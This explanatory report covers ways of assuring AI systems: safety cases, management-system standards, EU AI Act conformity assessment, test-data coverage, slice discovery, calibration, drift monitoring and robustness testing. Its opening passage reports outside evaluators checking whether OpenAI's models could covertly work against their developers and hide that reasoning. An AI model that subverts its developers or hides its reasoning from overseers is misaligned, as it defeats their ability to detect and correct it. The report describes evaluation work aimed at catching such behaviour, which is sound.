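OpenAI's arrangements are a more recent test of this reply. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It will assess four claims:

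- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model could hide its reasoning, finding no attempts would prove little. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion. Readers may therefore have to take some conclusions on trust.

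OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, after adding safeguards. Three weeks later, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that reviewers could stop a company in practice. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover expects that reviewers will have to rely on unprincipled judgement and that, under great pressure to continue, the safety case will become a stamp of approval, even though in principle a developer who cannot make the case would have to stop. The Nimrod inquiry gives some support to this worry, because the people who signed off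 that safety case were assessing far better-understood technology. A case about one model's release would also leave out other dangers, such as the theft of the company's methods.

### Numbers that look too exact

Some authors attach a probability to each claim and use these to calculate how confident a reader should be in the top-level claim. Suppose a case needs ten sub-claims to be true, and its author is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. The 95% for each sub-claim is usually a judgement, so a final figure like 59.9% would be far more precise than the estimates used to calculate it.

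Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed methods for such calculations in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017) and showed that the methods could produce implausible results. The calculations also rest on simplifications, such as assuming that the doubts are independent. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to show that any simplifications in a safety case are true enough for the decision at hand.

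A developer can avoid false precision by giving a confidence bound where there is a valid test and describing the remaining doubts in words. Someone must then read that description and decide whether to approve the system. Barrett and colleagues worry that a safety case no longer proves that anyone understands the system, because developers work under time pressure and AI can now write documents that merely look coherent. They want the person who approves a system to show that they can explain, challenge and revise the case, and use it to reason and make predictions. They have devised tests for this but have not yet tried them on decision-makers.

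## Certifying the developer's processes, and what the law requires

A safety case or a statistical acceptance test covers only one version of one system. People who hold the fourth view think both are too slow for software that keeps changing. Suppose a company updates its X-ray model every week. In the earlier example, a radiologist needed about 250 hours to label one test set, so the company would have to employ six or seven radiologists just to label test images. If a reviewer took a month to assess the safety case, customers would by then be using a model four versions newer than the one reviewed. On this view, an independent body should instead check whether the company reliably finds and corrects faults in its software, because that ability carries over from one version to the next.

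### Why assess the organisation

Tests before release also miss most very rare faults. Suppose an update introduces a fault that harms about one person a day. If the company notices and withdraws the update within a week, the fault harms about seven people, compared with more than 350 if the company takes a year. How quickly it responds depends on how it monitors its systems and handles complaints, which an auditor can examine in advance.

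Standards are slow to change as well. The European Commission wants to cut the average time for developing a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. A maximum error rate that a committee chose four years ago may make little sense for today's models, but a requirement to investigate every serious complaint would still be useful.

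The US Food and Drug Administration tried a version of this idea in a pilot programme that assessed the developers of medical software, so that trusted ones might face less review of each product. In 2017 it chose nine companies to take part, including Apple and Roche. It ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that the approach was not practical under existing law, which leaves open whether patients would have been as safe with less review of each product.

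### What an auditor checks under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for an *AI management system*. This means the policies, responsibilities and routines with which an organisation governs the AI it develops or uses. An auditor usually reads the documents first and then checks whether staff do what the documents describe. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. At the bank with the credit-scoring model, the auditor might ask:

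- Has the management adopted a policy on AI, and who is responsible for carrying it out?
- How does the bank assess risks, and has it separately assessed how its systems affect people outside the bank?
- Which of the 38 controls in the standard's annex does the bank apply, and why has it left out the others? (The controls cover matters such as data quality, testing, logging and dealings with suppliers.)
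- Does anyone inside the bank audit these routines, and does the management act on the results?
- When something last went wrong, did the bank find the cause and check that its correction worked?

The auditor also checks a few examples from start to finish. Suppose the bank's rules require it to retrain a model if the rates of wrongful refusals for women and men differ by more than three percentage points. The auditor asks for the latest test report, sees a gap of 6.2 points, and learns that nobody has acted on it. The bank has broken its own rule and must deal with this to get or keep the certificate. If its rules had allowed a gap of seven points, the auditor might have had nothing to object to, because the standard doesn't set a limit.

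### Two guides to risk management

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a risk assessment but leaves most of the method to the organisation. ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, helps with the method by adapting ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, to AI. Most of its steps are ones risk assessors already follow, from deciding which risks are acceptable to monitoring the results. It adds a list of typical sources of AI risk and relates the steps to the phases of the AI system's life cycle. It is guidance, so it sets no requirements of its own.

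The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary too. It groups the work into four functions, which for the pedestrian system might look like this:

- **Map:** describe where the car will drive, who could get hurt and which components the developer bought from others.
- **Measure:** choose metrics and test how often the detector misses people, including children and people in the dark.
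- **Manage:** decide which risks to reduce first, add safeguards, and plan how to switch the function off.
- **Govern:** settle who may approve a release and who has to listen when an engineer objects. This function supports the other three.

NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance, so the developer still has to decide how many missed pedestrians are too many.

A company can therefore follow both guides, hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still sell a detector that misses children. The certificate gives no error rate for any product. It may not apply to the product a customer wants to buy, because the company decides which of its activities the management system covers. In *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (BSI is the British Standards Institution), the trade publication Biometric Update advises companies to ask what an assessor examines,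 which requirements the assessor applies and who will recognise the certificate.

### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act combines duties for the process with duties for the product. Apart from its outright bans, its strictest rules for AI systems apply to the high-risk class. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that scores exams, sorts CVs or assesses credit, remote biometric identification, and safety components for robot-assisted surgery. (For systems below this class, companies can use a voluntary standard such as MISSION KI.)

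Most duties fall on the *provider*, which is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A bank that builds a credit model for its own use is a provider too. Five articles matter most for testing:

| Article | What the provider must do | For the credit model |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, reduce them, and keep doing so throughout the system's life | Fix the limits on defaults and unequal refusals, then test |
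| 10, data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, as free of errors as possible, and look for bias | Examine what is missing because the bank knows the outcome only for people it lent to |
| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it, and are aware that they may trust it too much | Give employees the information and authority to overturn a refusal |
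| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each, and state the accuracy in the instructions | Report the error rates and protect the model against manipulation |
| 17, quality management | Put procedures in writing for design, testing, data, monitoring and incident reports | Add what the bank's existing governance rules do not cover |

Articles 10, 14 and 15 mostly concern the product, and Article 17 concerns the organisation. Article 9 connects them by requiring the provider to run a continuous process that includes testing the product against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The bank therefore may not choose its fairness limit after seeing the result.

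However, these articles contain no figures for accuracy or error rates, so a provider has to work out what "appropriate" accuracy means. This is close to the first view, in which developers fit the criteria to each application.

The Act also makes some allowance for frequent changes. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

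### Self-assessment and notified bodies

Before selling a high-risk system or putting it into use, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which has two main routes. In one, *internal control*, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration that the system complies, and adds the CE mark. Authorities can inspect the system later, and a provider that broke the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

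Under the other route, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can ask for the training and test data, demand more tests or run its own. It also returns for regular audits. The kind of system determines the route:

| System | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring, exam scoring, CV sorting and most other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
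| Remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and some biometric categorisation | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied suitable harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components in products such as medical devices and toys | Whoever the law for that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety components in cars, aircraft, trains and machinery | Whoever the sector's own law requires | Depends on that law |

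So no outsider has to look at the bank's credit model before the bank starts using it. An authority might later object to a lax fairness limit, but by then the bank would already have used the model to refuse loans.

The pedestrian detector is in the last row. According to a legal update on Mondaq, the Act relies on motor vehicle legislation to incorporate requirements for AI. The 2026 amendment moved machinery into this group, and the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write the AI duties into the machinery rules.

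Biometric providers currently have less choice than the table shows. They may assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover the product requirements. The only standard cited so far covers quality management, so a provider that had to comply today would need a notified body.

Few organisations are ready for this work. DEKRA, a testing company, was the first accredited to assess these three kinds of biometric system under the Act, according to Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*. The Dutch Accreditation Council granted the accreditation in March 2026. Accreditation confirms that an assessor is competent, but an EU state must still designate it as a notified body. Biometric Update reports that DEKRA had not announced a designation by October.

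The British Standards Institution, a certifier as well as a standards body, announced three schemes on 14 October 2026:

- **Biometric systems:** the assessment follows the Act's procedure for notified bodies. It is a pilot, and until the institution has its designation, it can only help providers prepare.
- **Language model applications:** testers measure whether a finished application, such as a chatbot, gives correct and consistent answers. They include the company's own data, prompts and filters as well as the underlying model.
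- **Risk management for a product:** assessors use the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 23894 to examine how a developer handles the risks of one product. A successful developer gets a certificate, but this does not replace a conformity assessment.

The institution already certified organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, so a company could hold several certificates from it. Among the schemes behind them, only the one for language models mainly measures how well a system performs.

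### One finished standard

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, which were originally due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027. According to the regulation, late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures had made compliance harder than expected.

The Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

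The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component to AI systems that could harm people or property, so a function that merely adds convenience does not qualify. It lets more companies use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias when this is strictly necessary. Systems in service before the new dates generally fall under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. This gives a bank a reason to keep an old model unchanged, even if a redesign would make it fairer.

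CEN and CENELEC published the first standard, EN 18286:2026, in July 2026. It covers quality management for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains. After the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Providers who follow it are presumed to comply with Article 17, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes, but this presumption does not cover the accuracy of their products.

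Companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may wonder why they need another standard. In slides for a July 2026 webinar, the British Standards Institution (2026) compared the certificate with Article 17:

| Article 17 requires | What ISO/IEC 42001 offers |
|---|---|
| A compliance strategy, including conformity assessment | Nothing |
| Design, verification and validation of each AI system | Requirements for the process, and controls that the organisation selects |
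| Data management | Controls that the organisation selects |
| Monitoring of the product after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Reports of serious incidents | Nothing |
| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | Nothing |

The institution earns money from certification, so it may benefit if companies need a second standard. But the gaps are plausible, since an international management standard could hardly specify how to report an incident under EU law.

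The product-requirement standards on risk management, robustness, cybersecurity, data and bias were all still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament. Whether the final versions will set numerical thresholds is unsettled. General thresholds seem unlikely, because the same standard would have to suit both exam scoring and robot-assisted surgery, and Article 9 ties thresholds to each system's purpose. The standards could still prescribe how a provider chooses a metric and justifies its threshold. For general-purpose models, which have separate rules, the Commission had not requested standards by October. It refers developers to a code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

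### Can a good process produce a bad product?

A company can follow all its procedures and still release a bad system, because the procedures don't ensure that anyone thinks of the right test. If nobody on the team thinks of children, they will test the detector only on adults and document the result. An internal auditor will confirm that the test took place, and a manager will approve the release. Nessler and colleagues compared AI systems to medicines for the same reason.

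Defenders of process certification can reply that no test before release is complete either, and that a good organisation will learn from the first near miss. But that learning comes too late for anyone killed by the first error, and an organisation can learn only from errors it notices. If a car brakes for a traffic cone, the driver notices and may complain. A woman wrongly refused a loan cannot prove that she would have repaid it, and the bank never finds out. Even an excellent complaints procedure may not reveal that this keeps happening.

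Process certification is therefore most convincing where errors are easy to notice and do little damage. It might be enough for software that recommends music. It is much weaker for software used in lending or emergency braking, so it makes sense that the Act also places requirements on the product there.

The fourth view also depends on the other three, because an organisation can find its own faults only if it has criteria for what counts as a fault and tests that can reveal one. An audit cannot replace those criteria and tests, but it can give outsiders a reason to trust the company's own tests, so that they don't have to repeat every test after every update. This leaves open how far outsiders should trust the auditor.

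### Who writes the standards

Harmonised standards have legal effects, but elected politicians do not write them. The committee responsible for AI is Joint Technical Committee 21 of CEN and CENELEC. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that big technology companies dominate the committee's work. It also objected that the committee's minutes are not public and that the Commission does not require the standards bodies to name the committee's members and say whose interests they represent. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry in 2025.

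Companies have good reasons to take part, and the committee needs people who have built AI systems. But a large company can pay an employee to attend meetings for years, which few charities can afford. Companies may also prefer a standard that requires documented procedures to one that sets an error limit their products could fail. Procedures are also easier to agree on, so a process standard coming first does not prove that company influence was the reason.

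Other groups have some influence. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, 17 organisations with partner or liaison status could comment on the draft of the quality management standard. They include the European Trade Union Confederation, the consumer organisation ANEC and a network of equality bodies. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC writes that its experts contributed from the beginning and that the standard means stronger safeguards for consumers. This suggests that industry did not write the standard alone. However, national standards bodies vote on whether to adopt a European standard, so organisations that can only comment have less power.

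The Commission responded that it is not responsible for how the standards are drafted, according to MLex's *EU Commission says it's not responsible for drafting AI law standards*. It doesn't draft them, but it does request them and decide whether to cite them in the Official Journal. Without that citation, the standards give no presumption of conformity, so the Commission could presumably use these powers to ask for more openness.

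On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her requests are not legally binding. Under changes the Commission had already proposed in October, standards bodies would have stronger duties to involve civil society, researchers and small companies, and would face new transparency requirements. Standards developed under EU law would also be free for anyone to read. Parliament and the Council still have to agree, so these changes may come too late for the AI standards now in draft.

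## Does the test data represent real operation?

Suppose a car meets a partly hidden pedestrian on a rainy night once in every thousand encounters. A random sample of 3,000 encounters gives a good estimate of how often the detector misses people overall, but it will contain only about three such scenes, from which we can learn almost nothing about how the detector handles them. People who work with catalogues or safety cases would rather collect 300 of those scenes on purpose. They learn how the detector does in each condition, but someone has to judge which conditions to collect, and they can't work out an overall miss rate until they know how common each condition is.

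Both approaches need an accurate description of real operation. If a tester samples only the roads near the developer's office, the error limit holds only for those roads. If a catalogue omits rain, nobody collects rainy scenes.

### From a domain to a coverage figure

An operational design domain can restrict the weather, region, time of day or type of road, and car makers have standards for writing one. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, a 2026 paper, cites ISO 34503 (2023), which classifies the conditions, and ISO 34505 (2025), which covers evaluating scenarios and generating test cases from them.

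Wiesbrock points out that nobody can list every driving situation, so the tests should at least cover all the essential scenarios in the original design. He considers a simple tree of conditions too limited for this. Many researchers instead use an *ontology*, which also records how things relate to each other, for example that a parked van can hide a pedestrian.

The tester can then measure coverage. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for simulated driving tests, calculates it as the share of permitted values that occur in the tests. If the domain includes day, dusk and night but the tests include only day and dusk, coverage of lighting is two thirds. The method also counts pairs of values, because failures often come from combinations.

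Take three conditions with three values each: light (day, dusk, night), weather (clear, rain, fog) and visibility (the pedestrian is in full view, partly hidden or mostly hidden). Three scenes are enough to include every value once, but they cover only 9 of the 27 possible pairs. Nine well-chosen scenes cover all the pairs:

| | Clear | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Day** | Full view | Partly hidden | Mostly hidden |
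| **Dusk** | Partly hidden | Mostly hidden | Full view |
| **Night** | Mostly hidden | Full view | Partly hidden |

Pairwise coverage is now 100%, but the test data still has no scene with a partly hidden pedestrian on a rainy night. Covering every combination of the three conditions takes 27 scenes. With ten conditions of three values each, it takes 59,049 scenes, and testing each combination against the 0.1% error limit from the statistical acceptance test would take about 177 million failure-free cases.

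The tester has to judge which combinations of conditions matter. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that combinatorial testing and similar methods lack a systematic way to determine what coverage is meaningful. *WM-Cov* combines its figures into one score using weights that somebody has to set. A test set can also score 100% without including a condition that nobody listed, such as the presence of wheelchairs.

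### Searching for weak spots by hand

Coverage concerns the inputs, so a tester also has to find out where the model fails. ScrutinAI, a tool from Fraunhofer IAIS, shows a model's predictions next to the images and other information about them. *KI-Anwendungen systematisch prüfen und absichern* (Fraunhofer IAIS, 2023) describes how an analyst uses the tool to explore the data, form a hypothesis about a group of images, and examine that group. The analyst then uses the result to start another round.

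In *Using ScrutinAI for Visual Inspection of DNN Performance*, Görge, Haedecke and Mock (2023) applied the tool to a model for detecting bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. The 490 scans came from a public collection that had not been used in training. Three senior radiologists had labelled each scan, and another team had supplied a fourth set of labels.

The model's accuracy depended on whose labels they used. It was 92.4% against the fourth set and 88% against the third radiologist. They then grouped the scans by how many of the four sets recorded any bleeding:

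| Label sets that recorded bleeding | Scans | Model found bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 161 | 155 (96%) |
| Three | 37 | 25 (68%) |
| Two | 28 | 11 (39%) |
| One | 25 | 3 (12%) |

The model does well on clear cases. The low rates further down may not reflect model errors, because some of those scans may show no bleeding.

In the next round, 13 scans showed epidural bleeding, which lies between the skull and the brain's outer membrane. The model recognised one of them as epidural. In 11, it reported subdural bleeding, which lies just beneath that membrane. Epidural cases were scarce in the training data, so collecting more might help, but even experts find the two types hard to tell apart. Seven scans were officially labelled epidural and not subdural, and in four of those at least one radiologist had recorded subdural bleeding.

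None of this would show in an overall accuracy of around 90%. With ScrutinAI, an analyst still has to think of comparing the two kinds of bleeding and needs labels that make the comparison possible. Görge and colleagues work at the institute that built the tool, and they did not test whether using it helps analysts find more problems.

### Automatic slice discovery

A *slice* is a group of cases with something in common. For instance, a model that detects collapsed lungs may have learned to rely on the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment. It then misses patients who don't have a drain yet, who need the diagnosis most. Slice discovery programs search for such groups without anyone having to name them first.

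In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) represented images and texts as lists of numbers, placing similar images and the texts that describe them close together. Their program looks for clusters of images on which the model makes similar mistakes, then retrieves a text that describes each cluster. They ran 1,235 tests on photographs, medical images and brain-wave recordings, each with a known weak slice, meaning a group of inputs on which the model performs poorly. Domino found 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, but still missed nearly two thirds.

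People also have to interpret the clusters correctly. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed slices to 15 computer science students, who wrote down for each slice where they thought an object detector was failing. The researchers tested each hypothesis on a wider sample of matching images and counted it as correct if the detector's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below its accuracy on that type of object in general.

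The hypotheses were correct 73% of the time with Domino's slices, 49% with slices from another program, PlaneSpot, and 35% with randomly chosen errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Slices that looked convincing were no more reliable than the rest. When at least 15 of the 20 images shown fitted the student's description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall for the two programs.

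Because the programs select for errors, their examples can exaggerate a weakness. A detector may misclassify most of the twenty photographs of broccoli on pizza that a program selects, yet have handled hundreds of other pizzas correctly. A tester should therefore collect new images that fit the description and measure the error rate on those. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) add in *CB-SLICE* that automatic descriptions can give the wrong cause, because they often come from a second model with no connection to the one under test. Their alternative traces errors to concepts inside the tested model, but works only if developers built that model to predict such concepts before its final output.

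Slices of the test data are more useful to a safety assessor if they match the operational design domain. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao et al., 2025) starts from a list of conditions such as age, clothing colour and how much of a person is hidden. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, labels each person for these conditions, and a search program looks for the combinations of conditions with the highest error rates.

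Wrong labels make the measured miss rate inaccurate. Suppose the detector misses 40% of heavily hidden people and 10% of everyone else, and only 70% of the people whom CLIP labels as heavily hidden really are. The measured miss rate for that group is then 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 31%, instead of 40%. Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this, but the practical version of their correction assumes that the detector's errors are unrelated to CLIP's, which they found is not always true. CLIP also does worse on street scenes with poor light and hidden people, which are the scenes a tester most wants to label.

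Newer programs use language models to propose weaknesses. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used one to suggest conditions such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", then checked whether errors rose as images fitted the condition better. On a benchmark with 21 weaknesses that experts had defined for object detectors, the program recovered 90% of them, and 74% of its 102 suggestions were relevant. An earlier method recovered 71%, and 36% of its 3,666 suggestions were relevant. These figures probably overstate how well the program works, because Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, removed all errors that did not belong to a defined weakness, and used a language model to judge the matches. They also acknowledge that analysing the data may not reveal kinds of failure that are rare in it.

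### Synthetic scenes

If the data contain too few rainy nights, a developer can generate synthetic images of them, much as the KI-Absicherung project generated its street scenes. But a detector may perform better or worse on synthetic images than on real ones, so a tester can't correct for the difference just by adding a safety margin. The detector might miss a synthetic pedestrian because the skin looks like plastic, or find one easily because the simulated rain never leaves drops on the lens.

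It is better to copy real scenes in the simulator and run the model on both the originals and the copies. Gaidon, Wang and colleagues did this with five street videos in *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis* (2016), and found that car-tracking programs behaved similarly on both. When they changed the weather in the copies, performance sometimes fell sharply. But they had no real recordings of the same drives in fog, so they could not check the simulator in the conditions where testers need it most. Simulation is useful for finding which conditions to test with real images, but it is weaker evidence that a system has passed.

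### Checking a model's stated confidence

A model that reliably indicates when its predictions are uncertain is safer than you would expect from its error rate, because the system around it can respond, for example by slowing a car down or calling a doctor. Fraunhofer has developed a method called uncertAInty, with which a neural network estimates how certain each prediction is. Testers still have to check whether these estimates are realistic.

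A model is *calibrated* if it is right in 90% of the cases to which it assigns 90% confidence, and likewise at every other level. To measure how far it falls short, testers sort the cases into groups by confidence and compute the *expected calibration error*:

ECE = sum over all groups of (share of cases in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 40% of its cases but is right in only 75% of them, and is perfectly calibrated on the rest. Its average calibration error is 0.4 × |0.75 − 0.9| + 0.6 × 0 = 0.06. Out of 1,000 cases, 400 are in the overconfident group. Despite the small average error, a hospital that trusted the stated confidence would expect 40 errors in that group and get 100. Developers should therefore report the gap between confidence and accuracy for each group, especially at the confidence level above which nobody checks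 the result.

Even a calibration error of zero can mislead. If a model is overconfident at night and underconfident by day, the two errors can cancel out within a group. A model that gives every patient the same 7% risk of an illness is perfectly calibrated if 7% of patients have it, but it doesn't help a doctor tell which patients are more likely to be ill.

*Conformal prediction* gives a formal guarantee. Instead of one answer, the system returns a set of possible answers, such as "epidural or subdural", and the method controls how often the set contains the right one. Imagine a brain-scan model that has to choose one label per scan:

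1. The tester takes 999 labelled scans that the developers did not use for training.
2. For each scan, the tester computes a score that is high if the model gave the correct label a low probability.
3. The tester sorts the scores and notes the 950th smallest.
4. For a new scan, the set includes every label whose score does not exceed that value.

If the new scan comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the set contains the right label. This works with any model, though a poor one will produce sets too large to be useful.

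The method assumes that the old and new scans are *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information. A new scanner or a different mix of patients can break that assumption, and then the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee is also only an average across patients. Epidural bleeding occurred in 13 of the 490 scans above, or 2.7%, so the sets could miss the right label for every patient with epidural bleeding and still contain the right label 97% of the time overall. The tester could calibrate each type of bleeding separately, but with only 13 epidural scans, a 95% guarantee would force the system to include "epidural" in every set.

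Testers can build on existing software for such checks. The proceedings edited by Görge, Haedecke and colleagues include a short paper by Eisl, Bernhardt and colleagues on SafeAI-Kit, a software toolbox that evaluates AI systems and focuses on measuring uncertainty.

### Inputs outside the domain

A network's confidence score is least reliable on inputs unlike the training data, where the network can be badly wrong and still have a score of 99%. Many systems therefore check for such inputs separately. SMIRK, for example, uses a separate model to reject unfamiliar images. Such a check may measure how far an image is from the training images, or how well a network trained on normal images can reconstruct it. The developer sets a limit beyond which the system rejects the input.

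The limit at which a check rejects an image is a compromise between missing images from outside the domain and rejecting normal ones. Suppose one image in 1,000 comes from outside the domain, and the check catches 95% of these but also rejects 5% of normal images. Among 100,000 images, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so a car that braked at every alarm would be undrivable.

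The 95% also depends on which images from outside the domain the tester chose. A check that easily rejects photographs of kitchens may accept a street in light fog. The detector can also still fail on an image well inside the domain, so this check can't replace the search for weak spots.

### Monitoring for drift

Once a system is in use, a monitoring program can compare recent inputs with the test data. One measure, widely used in credit scoring, is the *population stability index*. For each category, the program subtracts the share in the test data from the share in the recent inputs, then multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the recent share to the test share. The index is the sum of the results.

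If night scenes made up 20% of the test images and 40% of last month's images, the index is 0.2 × ln(0.4/0.2) + (−0.2) × ln(0.6/0.8), or about 0.20. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is harmless and one above 0.25 calls for action, so this result would prompt a closer look. These limits are conventions, not directly tied to the damage a change could do. Some alarms also occur by chance, and a program that runs more tests will tend to get more of them.

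An alarm shows that the inputs have changed, but the model may still work as well as before. It is more dangerous when the model gets worse while the inputs stay the same. In a recession, a bank's applicants may have the same incomes and debts as before but default twice as often. The inputs and the model's predictions look normal, so the bank discovers the problem only months later, from the defaults. To detect this kind of drift, someone has to keep finding out the right answers, at least for a random sample of cases.

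### A sepsis model at a new hospital

Epic, an American supplier of hospital software, used data from 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems to develop a model that warns doctors when a patient may be getting sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an *area under the curve* of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

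In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues examined the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine from December 2018 to October 2019. The area under the curve was 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

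Part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis. The timing of predictions also has a large effect on the score. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues studied the model at the same institution and got 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. A late prediction can draw on tests and treatments that doctors ordered because they already suspected an infection. Test data must therefore match both when and where people will use the prediction.

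### What this means for the four views

The sepsis results support the case for a statistical acceptance test, provided that someone repeats it where the system will be used. A certificate based on the original three health systems would not have protected Michigan, however many patients it covered. Suppose Michigan had required the model to catch at least 60% of sepsis cases. With a true detection rate of 33%, the model would have caught about 17 of the first 50. A model that met the requirement would do that badly less than once in 5,000 such tests. At its rate of sepsis, Michigan would see 50 cases in about 750 stays, or roughly a week.

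Catalogues rightly include questions about coverage, since a random sample provides little evidence about rare conditions. They should also require error rates for each condition, because a system can perform terribly in one condition even when the test scenes cover all of them. Where a catalogue lets developers justify coverage in words, an assessor could reasonably ask them which weak spots they searched for and how they confirmed them on new data.

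In a safety case, the claim that the test data represent real operation can stop being true after release. The developer should state in advance which changes, such as a new scanner, would lead them to withdraw the claim.

Drift is the best argument for assessing the developer's processes, because no test before release can cover a change that has not happened yet. But an auditor should check what the monitoring compares, because a company that tracks only the model's inputs could follow its procedure perfectly and never learn that the model misses two thirds of the patients it is supposed to find.

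## Can attack tests show that a system is robust and secure?

A random sample of street scenes shows how a detector performs in normal use. It contains almost no scenes that somebody prepared to fool the detector, so testers have to attack the system themselves. A successful attack reveals a weakness, but a failed one doesn't show that the system is secure, because someone with more time or a better idea might still succeed.

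Some researchers prefer to prove mathematically that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. Such a proof also covers attacks within that limit that nobody has invented yet. But the limit usually applies to tiny changes in pixel values, and nobody can fully describe in mathematical terms how rain, dirt or a sticker can change a street scene. A valid proof can therefore be limited to changes that hardly matter in use.

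### Accidental disturbances

Noise, blur and bad weather occur without an attacker choosing them to exploit a model's weak points, so testers can simply imitate them. They add one disturbance at a time to the test images, at several strengths, and measure how much accuracy falls. A criterion should name the disturbance, its strength and the largest acceptable loss. For the pedestrian detector, the criterion could be that light motion blur raises the miss rate by at most one percentage point. Each disturbance needs its own limit, as in the Fraunhofer catalogue.

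Research models do well in such tests. RobustBench publicly ranks image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks. In August 2025 the top model on that list classified 96.56% of the original images correctly and 92.78% of the artificially corrupted ones.

The French research programme Confiance.ai has turned this kind of test into a procedure, which Awadid and Robert describe in the proceedings edited by Görge and colleagues. The requirement must state how much the model's behaviour may change under a disturbance of a given strength. An engineer then chooses a tool, disturbs the test data, and compares the model's results on the original and disturbed data.

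Suppose a model inspects welds, and its accuracy may fall by at most two points when the light is 20% dimmer. The procedure distinguishes three outcomes:

- Accuracy falls by 1.5 points, so the model meets the requirement.
- It falls by 2.3 points. The engineer reduces the dimming until the loss is within two points, perhaps at 17%.
- It falls by 15 points. The engineer reports this and stops, because further tests are not worthwhile.

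In the second case, the model has still failed the original requirement. The 17% figure is useful only if the factory can keep its lighting within that range, which would narrow the operational design domain. Awadid and Robert also suggest continuing until the disturbance is close to zero, whatever the threshold, to learn more about the model's range.

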